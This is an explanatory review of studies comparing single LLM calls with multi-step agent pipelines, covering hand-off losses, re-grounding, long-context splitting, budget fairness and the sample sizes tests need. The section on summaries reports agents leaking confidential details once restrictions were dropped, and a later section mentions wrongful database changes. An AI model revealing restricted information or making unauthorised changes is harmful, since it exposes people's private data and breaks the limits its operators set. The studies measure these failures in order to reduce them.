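Re-grounding a step lengthens its prompt, and the extra length alone might have improved the answers. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks, leaving at most one word visible. These prompts contained at least 60% of the tokens that re-grounding adds. On GSM-Hard, the blanks lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point in the three models tested, so extra length without content did not help. They did not run this test on MATH-500.

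Showing half of the problem's words also recovered almost nothing, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of the tax. This makes sense if solving a problem requires every relationship in it. For example, a reader who sees that Ana has twice as many stamps as someone else, but not who that is, still has to guess.

### Keeping the relationships

The wording of a single instruction can account for much of the tax. In a three-step pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied what one step had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. One instruction asked only for the numerical quantities and the question, while the other also asked for "every relationship stated between them". The table shows the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

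| What the step passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, relationships and the question | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

In prose, leaving out the relationships added 7 points to the tax. Using a list but keeping the relationships added 2.5 points, and using a list without them added 32. Perhaps a model writing prose tends to mention relationships even when it isn't asked to, since a sentence about Maya's 15 extra stamps almost has to say who she has more than.

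Asking a list-writing step to keep the relationships between quantities reduced the tax in all nine models tested on MATH-500 and in three of four on GSM-Hard. With this instruction, the first call in the stamp example would add "Maya has 15 more than Tom" and "Ana has twice as many as Tom", so the second call would not have to guess.

Removing mathematical terms such as "numerical quantities" from the three-step pipeline's instructions reduced the loss for the short list by 11.5 to 35 points in each of the seven models that had one. Part of the loss may therefore come from instructions that suit some competition problems badly, since geometry and algebra problems often involve more than numbers. But similar rewording did not remove the loss in a four-step pipeline, where gemma-3-12B lost 45 points with the new wording and 35.5 with the old.

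In a four-step pipeline, the tax was also usually higher when the receiving step had to output only an expression than when it could reason first. For gemma-4-12B on MATH-500, this restriction added about 14 points to the tax, while the choice between a short list and a full prose restatement made a difference of about 1 point.

### Where to show the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested which step should see the original problem again when only one can. In their pipeline, the first hand-off kept the relationships and the second dropped them. In all seven models and on both benchmarks, showing the problem to the step after the loss worked better than showing it to the step before, even though everything later depends on that earlier step.

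For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the later step raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25 points gained by re-grounding every step, while re-grounding only the earlier step lowered it by 2.5 points. Re-grounding the earlier step lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500, by 0.5 to 7 points, but for only three on GSM-Hard.

The stamp example shows why the earlier repair fails. The call that writes the list already had the relationships in its input, but its instructions were to list only quantities, so including the problem a second time does not change what it passes on. The next call needs the problem because it has to choose between 40 + 15 and 40 − 15.

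A developer cannot always find the lossy hand-off by reading the prompts. Bu and colleagues proposed a rule that predicted which steps would lose accuracy from the type of hand-off and whether the receiving step could reason. They committed to their predictions before testing the rule on two new pipelines, where it failed. They recommend re-grounding one step at a time and measuring the change.

### When the first step is wrong

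Re-grounding can also help when a hand-off contains an error. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a false intermediate result and a wrong answer in the first step of a four-step pipeline. They tested four models on 120 GSM-Hard problems, with thinking off. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy as they re-grounded more of the later steps, starting with the one that received the false result.

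| Later steps that saw the problem | With the planted error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 57% |
| 1 | 53% | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 87% |
| 3 | 60% | 87% |

The first re-grounded step produced most of the gain and added only about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 920. Accuracy also rose by 30 points when no error was planted, so repairing the ordinary hand-off accounted for much of the improvement.

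Re-grounding still raised accuracy in all four models when each step also received all the earlier outputs. Those outputs included the planted error but not the original problem.

A reviewing call had the same limitation. A reviewer given the original problem raised accuracy on the faulty pipelines by 36 to 61 points more than a reviewer without it. The reviewer without the problem changed no results for the two Qwen models, and when there was no error to find, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

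The number and type of steps also mattered. Without a planted error, the strict four-step pipeline was 12.5 to 31.7 points less accurate than a single call for three of the four models. A three-step pipeline (understand, solve, answer), which left the whole solution to one step, was about as accurate as a single call for all four.

### How far the tax applies

The strict version is an extreme case. Bu and colleagues note that no widely used agent framework limits each step to the previous message by default. AutoGen, for example, passes on the conversation history. A developer may still end up with a strict pipeline when a summary has to fit a short length limit, but it is unclear how often this happens. The strict version also hides the outputs of earlier steps along with the problem, so the tax includes any harm from that too.

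The largest model tested in *The Decomposition Tax* had 24 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier models have. The researchers wrote the pipelines by hand, and both main benchmarks were mathematical. They could make a clean comparison with only one other task, joining the last letters of words, and only for two models. Splitting the work caused a smaller loss on this task in all four comparisons. In one, Qwen2.5-7B lost 27 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on the letter task.

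The study also did not match token use across pipelines. Re-grounded pipelines typically used 17% more tokens than strict ones. The test with blanks shows that longer prompts alone do not help, but the study did not let the strict pipeline use the same number of tokens for more reasoning or a second attempt.

### Facts survive but rules do not

Summaries of conversations also lose relationships, particularly between a fact and the rule for using it. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration. Each included facts that the next agent needed, sensitive details, and restrictions such as "for the coordinator only". A model summarised the exchange for the next agent, and a judge scored how well the summary preserved the facts and restrictions, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved).

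In summaries limited to 25 words, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B kept nearly all the facts, averaging 0.97 or higher. Restrictions scored 0.56 to 0.69, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 in the baseline summaries. The models completely dropped between 25% and 39% of the restrictions but none of the facts.

A weakened rule gave little protection. In tests where the sensitive detail reached the next agent, GPT-5-mini revealed it in 44 of 48 outputs when there was no restriction and in 35 when the restriction was a vague "use discretion". An explicit statement that the detail was confidential reduced this to 2. (A second judge, which also counted paraphrases and hints, found more leaks but a similar pattern.)

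Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a related loss in workflows. An agent may correctly find that a condition must be met before work can continue, but the hand-off turns the condition into a caveat that the next agent can acknowledge and ignore. When the researchers passed on the original status directly, every such condition survived. For example, if the first model call in a hospital's workflow outputs that a patient may enter a trial only after a repeat creatinine test, a summary that reads "eligible; repeat creatinine suggested" makes the required test optional.

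Wang and colleagues got better results when they recorded restrictions in a separate field that listed who could see each fact. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked no restricted facts in 48 tests each. But the researchers took those lists from their own answer key, and a pipeline would first have to extract the restrictions accurately. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the models leaked in 11 and 15 tests, respectively.

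### Three losses when dividing a long input

Dividing a long document between calls can cause a similar loss. Each call reads original text, but only part of it, so it may miss a relationship between two parts. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for deciding when the division is worthwhile. In the paper's system, worker calls each read one portion and a manager call merges the results.

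Splitting a long text among several worker calls can go wrong in three ways. First, workers can miss links between portions, such as when one note records a heart attack and another gives its date. Second, each worker can make errors within its own portion, and these tend to increase with the portion's length. Third, the manager, which merges the workers' results, can combine correct partial results badly.

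To define these precisely, they compare the system's score with an ideal score and write the share it keeps as a product:

overall share = share kept despite cut links × share kept in merging × share kept despite worker errors

The first share is the best possible manager's score with perfect partial results, divided by the ideal score. The second is the real manager's score with perfect partial results, divided by the best possible manager's score with the same results. The third is the real manager's score with the workers' actual results, divided by its score with perfect ones. Multiplying the three shares gives the fraction of the ideal score that the system keeps, so if each share is 90%, it keeps 73%. If each loss is measured as the negative logarithm of its share, the three losses add up to the total.

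Their condition for when splitting does better compares how fast losses grow. Suppose a single call's loss grows faster than in proportion to the input length *T*, while each portion of the split task has a fixed size and adds at most a fixed loss *c*, including its share of the loss from cut links and merging. The number of portions is proportional to *T*, so the split system's total loss grows at most in proportion to *T*. The single call's loss per token keeps rising, so beyond some length its total loss exceeds the split system's, even if the workers are weaker models.

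The proof shows that such a length exists but not what it is, and the split system may also be performing badly at that length. The result depends on both assumptions. If accuracy barely falls with length, splitting may never perform better. If a task depends on links throughout the document, cutting them may lose too much for the second assumption to hold.

### A task that splits well and one that does not

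Xu and colleagues tested the framework on inputs of 128,000 tokens. One task was to find a number by rank, such as the second smallest in a long list, and another was to identify a character whose name was hidden in a dialogue script. The table shows accuracy with one call and with the input split into portions of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
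|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number by rank | 11% | 45% to 55% | 9% | 39% to 57% |
| Look up the value for a key | 60% | 98% to 100% | 15% | 91% to 100% |
| Identify the hidden character | 19% | 12% to 18% | 18% | 4% to 17% |

Splitting improved number-finding at every portion size. It also let both models beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 33% in a single call. A worker can find the smallest numbers in its portion without knowing what the other portions contain.

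Identifying the character requires clues about how people speak and relate to each other, which may be anywhere in the script. Splitting the script did not help either model at any portion size. Llama's accuracy was 4% with the smallest portions and 17% with the largest, which separated the fewest related clues.

Overlapping the portions did not solve this problem. Llama's accuracy on the character task did not change when neighbouring portions shared 1,000 tokens. An overlap can preserve a link across one boundary but cannot connect the first scene with the last.

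The models date from 2024, but input length still affects newer ones. In *Oolong* (2025), which tests how well models combine information from across the input, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91% at 8,000 tokens to 62% at 128,000.

A test with a newer model also found that accuracy falls when splitting cuts the links between facts. In *ChunkRank*, Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 documents either whole or in portions. On questions that needed one fact, the two designs were about equally accurate, at 35% and 36% on one set and 57% and 59% on another. On questions that combined several facts, the whole-document design scored 55.1% and the split design 34.6%. The comparison put splitting at an unusual disadvantage because the documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, the portions were 256 tokens long, and the system took the first answer from any portion instead of merging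 the answers.

### What each portion should return

Good merging depends on asking each worker for the information the manager will need. Suppose one portion contains 3, 8 and 20, another contains 5, 9 and 30, and the task is to find the second smallest number overall. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its portion, the manager receives only 8 and 9 and can't find the answer, which is 5. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 3, 8, 5 and 9 and can find it.

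Xu and colleagues had a planner model rewrite the instructions in this way, which gave better results than prompting each worker with the original task. They attribute the improvement to better merging. But in this example, even a perfect manager could not recover the 5 from 8 and 9, so the failure began with what the workers returned. The three losses are easier to distinguish in the formula than to measure, and Xu and colleagues had to estimate them indirectly.

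For the patient record, a call that reads one note should return every heart attack and every change of medication with its date. A later call or a program can then compare the dates to decide whether the patient had a heart attack within six months of stopping a drug. Wornow and colleagues found that GPT-4 became slightly more accurate when each note had its own call, which suggests that such links between notes need not rule out splitting the task.

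Letting the model choose the portions is more flexible. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the long input stays outside the model's context, and the model can call other models on parts of it. The tests with GPT-5 included inputs longer than its 272,000-token context window. The model still has to decide what information each smaller call needs.

### When a hand-off is worth its cost

Splitting a chain of steps is worthwhile when the errors it prevents by shortening the context outweigh those it causes at the hand-offs. Anchan and Sen (2026) express this condition as a formula in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, comparing one agent that keeps its whole history with a series of agents that each start from a summary. They measure each loss as the negative logarithm of a success probability, so losses from different steps can be added.

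Their example is checking a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds *k* = 400 tokens to the history, and a summary takes *s* = 300 tokens. Each extra token in the context adds λ = 0.000005 to the loss at a step, and each hand-off adds *h* = 0.02 to the loss, roughly a 2% chance of failure. These values are illustrative.

At transaction *t*, the single agent has *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* more tokens in its context than an agent starting afresh. Averaged from the second transaction to the last, for a ledger of *L* transactions, the difference is *kL*/2 − *s*. Handing off after every transaction wins when the average loss from those extra tokens is greater than the loss from a hand-off:

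λ(*kL*/2 − *s*) > *h*, or *L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

With the example's values, the threshold is 21.5, so one agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions and separate agents do better from 22 onwards. On long ledgers, handing off less often works even better, and the best interval is about √(2*h*/(λ*k*)), or 4.5 transactions. If length did not reduce accuracy, λ would be zero and no hand-off would improve accuracy.

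Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task. From those measurements, they predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to beat a single agent once the ledger reached about 10 transactions. The split system did beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at about 10 is unconfirmed.

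## How far can comparisons between one call and many be trusted?

When a pipeline does better than a single call, the number of calls is rarely the only difference. The pipeline may also have used more tokens, received fuller instructions or worked from different text. An expert may have chosen its steps. Another model may have graded the answers, and the grades may measure accuracy when the question is about hallucination. Any of these can make splitting look more or less helpful than it is.

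### Unequal tokens

Thirteen calls use more tokens than one, and extra tokens can often improve accuracy even when the task isn't split. The simplest way to use them is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems, in which several model sessions exchange text. Five of the studies compared these systems with both a single answer and a vote over repeated answers. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the vote. In most of those 53, its lead over the single answer was small enough to be due to chance.

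One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), had five copies of a model answer a question and then debate it. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a vote on the five initial answers 74.7%. The debate therefore made the results worse than the vote alone and used more computation.

Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and many of the systems debated a whole question instead of dividing it. The review therefore shows that pipelines' gains sometimes come from extra tokens, but not how often.

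Extra tokens may explain why a pipeline beats a single call, but if the pipeline loses despite having more tokens, a smaller budget would be unlikely to help it. The small gain that Wornow and colleagues found at ten times the cost is therefore weak evidence for splitting. Madhwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate with separate calls, which is stronger evidence against splitting because those calls used several times as many tokens.

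Researchers also have to decide which tokens to equalise. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested customer-service agents and found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the multi-agent system for rereading its prompts, so they matched the number of tokens each system wrote.

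### The same reasoning budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026), Tran and Kiela gave single-agent and multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several facts. In their main pipeline, one call planned the steps, further calls worked through them in order with equal shares of the budget, and a last call combined the results. They also tested four other designs, including a debate.

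The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and question sets.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single call | Steps in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no design had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upwards, the single call had the highest average, though its lead over debate almost vanished at the largest budgets. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, debate beat the ordinary single call by 3 to 5 points on MuSiQue, the harder question set, at every budget from 500 tokens upwards. Tran and Kiela's conclusion that single agents match or beat the alternatives depends partly on treating systems with overlapping confidence intervals as tied.

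The budgets were upper limits, and the designs used different shares of them. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible reasoning in the pipeline as in the single call. The single call was still more accurate, so this imbalance strengthens the result.

Out of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only with the single call and 72 right only with the pipeline. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final response. The same happened with the single call in 9 of the 72.

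### Can a message add information?

Tran and Kiela explain their result with the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single call can see, and *M* the message that one step of a pipeline passes to the next. The model writes *M* using only *C*, so *M* cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

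Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality also limits accuracy, so no reader of *M* can be right more often than the best possible reader of *C*. If the best possible reader of *M* is right 80% of the time, a reader of *C* could write *M*, apply the same method and also be right 80% of the time. It might do better by using whatever *M* leaves out. In the stamp problem, a reader of the original text can write the list of quantities, but a reader of the list can't recover the original text.

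This argument applies to the best possible reader, but real models often use their context poorly. Let *C̃* be the information a model actually uses. *M* can contain more information than *C̃* without violating the theorem. If a model overlooks a date in the middle of ten notes, a call that reads only the note containing the date may find it and pass it on.

To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text they gave to Qwen3 30B. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single call did better than the pipeline, but at 70% the pipeline did better. When they deleted 70% of the tokens, the single call kept a small lead, and when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, it led at every level. A long patient record is more like text with irrelevant sentences than text with random words, so these results give little support for splitting an ordinary long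 document.

The inequality also has no term for tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a real model can improve by doing more computation on the same text, and that exchanging messages is one way to do this. The inequality therefore can't predict which design will perform better with equal budgets, and it doesn't favour the single call if every step receives the original problem or if one step can get new information from a search engine or another tool.

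### Where several agents helped and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The latest version, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. Their single agent uses tools over several turns, so it is not a single call, but it keeps its whole history in one context. The four multi-agent designs divide the work between agents that work independently, report to a coordinator, debate, or both report to a coordinator and debate.

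| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The relative changes ranged from an 80.8% gain in financial analysis to a 70.0% loss in Minecraft, and averaged −0.3%. The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could read the news while another read company filings. Crafting an item in Minecraft took a few steps in a fixed order. When several agents shared the work, one looked up the recipe, one checked an inventory that all of them could see, and one did the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

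The study tried to predict results like these from measurements of the model, task and design. Its 20-parameter formula explained 37.3% of the variation in success rates on combinations left out of the fitting. A four-parameter version, based on model capability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little.

Kim and Liu (2026) announced an earlier version of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* in January 2026, reporting that their formula picked the best design for 87% of "unseen tasks". The latest version applies the 87% to held-out combinations within the same benchmarks, which is a much easier test. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web research task, the formula picked the wrong design for all three.

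They also propose a rule that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The statistical term behind this threshold is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. In a separate check, the predicted direction was right in 15 of 16 cases, but each case had only 20 tasks. The check also compared the single agent with whichever multi-agent design did best, which makes a gain by chance more likely.

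Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their multi-agent system did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and service, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain, the multi-agent system scored 13 and 22 points lower. However, the results were too variable to show whether the effect of adding agents depends on how capable the single agent is.

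It is also unclear how well Kim and colleagues matched the budgets. They report equal reasoning tokens for all designs. Yet the single agent had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the most complex design, with almost the same success rate. Both can be true only if the per-token figure counts other tokens, such as repeated prompts, in which case the study matched reasoning tokens but not total tokens.

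### Different instructions

Pipelines often have more detailed prompts than single calls because each step needs its own, so a difference in results may come from the prompts rather than the splitting. Zhang avoided this problem by writing equally detailed instructions for every design, but few studies do. More detailed prompts can have a larger effect than splitting, as the clearer definitions did in the trial-matching experiment.

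Tran and Kiela also tried a single call with an added instruction to identify ambiguities in the question and choose an interpretation before answering. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MuSiQue from 33% to 37%. On the other question set, with 500 tokens, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 45%. If only one design had received that instruction, the instruction's effect would have looked like an effect of the design.

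### Different text

The decomposition tax is one example of how much a result can depend on what each step sees. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a more extreme case, in which ten facts together identified the right person out of four. Five agents each saw all four facts that pointed to the wrong person, but only two of the six that pointed to the right one. Llama 3.1 8B was right 18% of the time when the agents debated and 8% when they only voted, so debate seemed to help compared with voting. But one call that saw all ten facts was right 93% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate.

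Missing information may also have made the multi-agent system in Yang and Shi's study look worse. The planning agent never saw the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. About three quarters of the planning agent's orders to change the database were not executed exactly as written. The researchers had planned to fix this and repeat the test, but they reported the original system and disclosed the problem.

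### Steps chosen by an expert

An expert who divides a task well does part of the work, as in MAKER and in the hand-checked sub-questions of Madhwal and colleagues, so these results overstate what a pipeline can do when the model has to plan its own steps. A token count also leaves out the expert's time.

Trying many pipelines and reporting the best one creates a similar problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. False benefits appeared 24.6% of the time when the analysis did not account for the search. A stricter procedure reduced this to 2.0%.

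### Who grades the answers, and for what

Grading answers against a known solution is fairly easy for a model, and Tran and Kiela used one this way. Asking a model which of two long answers is better, without a known solution, is much riskier. The judge may prefer a longer answer or one in its own style. It may also overlook omissions, as the judges of clinical notes did, and then a design that silently drops content will lose few points for it.

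Even when answers are graded correctly, overall success rates can hide changes in how often particular errors occur. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adding a coordinator reduced contradictions and lowered the rate of failures to use earlier information to 8%, from between 16% and 25%. Overall success barely changed, going from 46.6% to 46.3%.

The opposite can happen too. Yang and Shi's multi-agent system had a success rate 28 points lower on average than the single agent's. It didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, but many of its other failures were cases of running out of budget or doing nothing. A low score could therefore reflect omissions as well as false or harmful actions, or even honest answers of "not documented" if the grader counts them as wrong.

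### One applied study, step by step

Many of these problems occur together in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, compared five ways to reduce hallucination in industrial work. One method replaced a single call with a chain of four calls.

The task was to report on a failure of a company's business software at 02:14. The prompt listed six symptoms, including a full pool of database connections, a server at 97% of its memory and a surge in traffic to 40 times the normal level. In the single call, GPT-5-chat had to find the cause, rank the affected components, plan the repair and write an incident report. In the chain, each of these jobs had its own call, which received the original description and the results of the earlier calls.

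Freeman and colleagues ran both designs 100 times on this one prompt. The same model then compared each pair of responses for accuracy, clarity and directness, and gave each pair one overall verdict. It rated the chain better in 80 pairs, equal in 19 and worse in one.

The design was fair in some ways, since both versions used the same model and the same four jobs, and every step of the chain saw the original problem. But the chain made four calls, and the researchers didn't measure the tokens or cost of each method. The chain also received fuller instructions. For example, only its prompts asked for a table giving a reason for each severity rating, and the judge was told to reward clear structure. According to the published algorithm, the chain returns only the report from its last call, while the single call returns all four parts, so the judge may have compared two different kinds of document.

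The judge had no answer key, so it could assess whether a cause was plausible but not whether it was true. The researchers say they randomly swapped the order of the responses to prevent bias, but the judge's prompt labels them "Control" and "Method", so swapping them doesn't hide which is which. A person reviewed 20 of the judge's verdicts, but those were for a different method.

Nobody counted false statements or missing items, so the 80% preference for the chain doesn't show that hallucination fell, let alone by 80%. The preference itself is unlikely to be due to chance, because the chain won 80 of the 81 comparisons that had a winner. But all 100 runs used the same prompt, so they show only that this model consistently preferred the chain's response to this outage, not how the chain would do on another. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the results as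 signals from their own setting.

Another pipeline in the study used one call to extract facts from a request for a project plan and a second to write the plan. The judge preferred its plan to a single call's in 34 of 100 runs and rated it worse in 41, often because it left out items such as monitoring and security. The researchers think the pipeline did badly because the second call didn't receive the original request, and a revised version that included the request won 8 of 10 runs. That explanation fits the decomposition tax, but the prompt they print for the first version already includes the request. If they used that prompt, something else caused the omissions.

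### A fair test

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether to check its 13 rules in one call or in 13. Both designs should use the same model, the full patient record and the same definitions of the rules. If one design requires a quotation to support each verdict, the other should too. The hospital should develop both on one group of patients and test them on another.

A comparison should also give both designs the same token budget and report the tokens read and written separately. If 13 calls need more tokens than one, the single-call design can use the difference for longer reasoning or for several complete attempts and a vote. If the pipeline still does better, extra tokens alone don't easily explain its advantage.

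People who know the records, but not which design produced each response, should then grade the responses. They should keep separate counts of fabrications, omissions and honest statements that the record lacks an answer.

The test also needs enough patients. If both designs process the same patients, only those on which they disagree show which design is better. Suppose they disagree on 15% of patients: only the pipeline is right on 10%, and only the single call is right on 5%. The true difference in accuracy is then 5 percentage points.

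Score each patient 1 if only the pipeline is right, −1 if only the single call is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference, *d* = 0.05. If *q* is the share of patients on which the designs disagree, the variance of the scores is *q* when there is no real difference and *q* − *d*² when there is. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of patients needed is:

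*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²))² / *d*²

With *q* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.05, this gives about 470 patients. A 15% disagreement rate is realistic, since the two designs that Tran and Kiela compared question by question disagreed on 17% of questions with one model and 13% with another.

| True difference | Cases on which the designs disagree | Paired cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | About 120 |
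| 5 points | 13% | About 410 |
| 5 points | 15% | About 470 |
| 5 points | 17% | About 530 |
| 2 points | 15% | About 2,940 |

Small tests can fail to detect even a consistent advantage. If a single call and a pipeline get different results on 15% of tasks, they would differ on three tasks in a 20-task test. Even if the pipeline did better on all three, that would be weak evidence, because two equally good designs would have a one in four chance of all three tasks favouring the same design.

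The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Thirteen verdicts on one patient are not 13 independent cases, because one misread date can affect several of them. Repeated runs on the same patient also add no new cases. Fabrications may be much rarer than wrong verdicts. If only 3% of patients had a fabrication under one design but not the other, and the true fabrication rates differed by 1 percentage point, the hospital would need about 2,350 patients to detect the difference.
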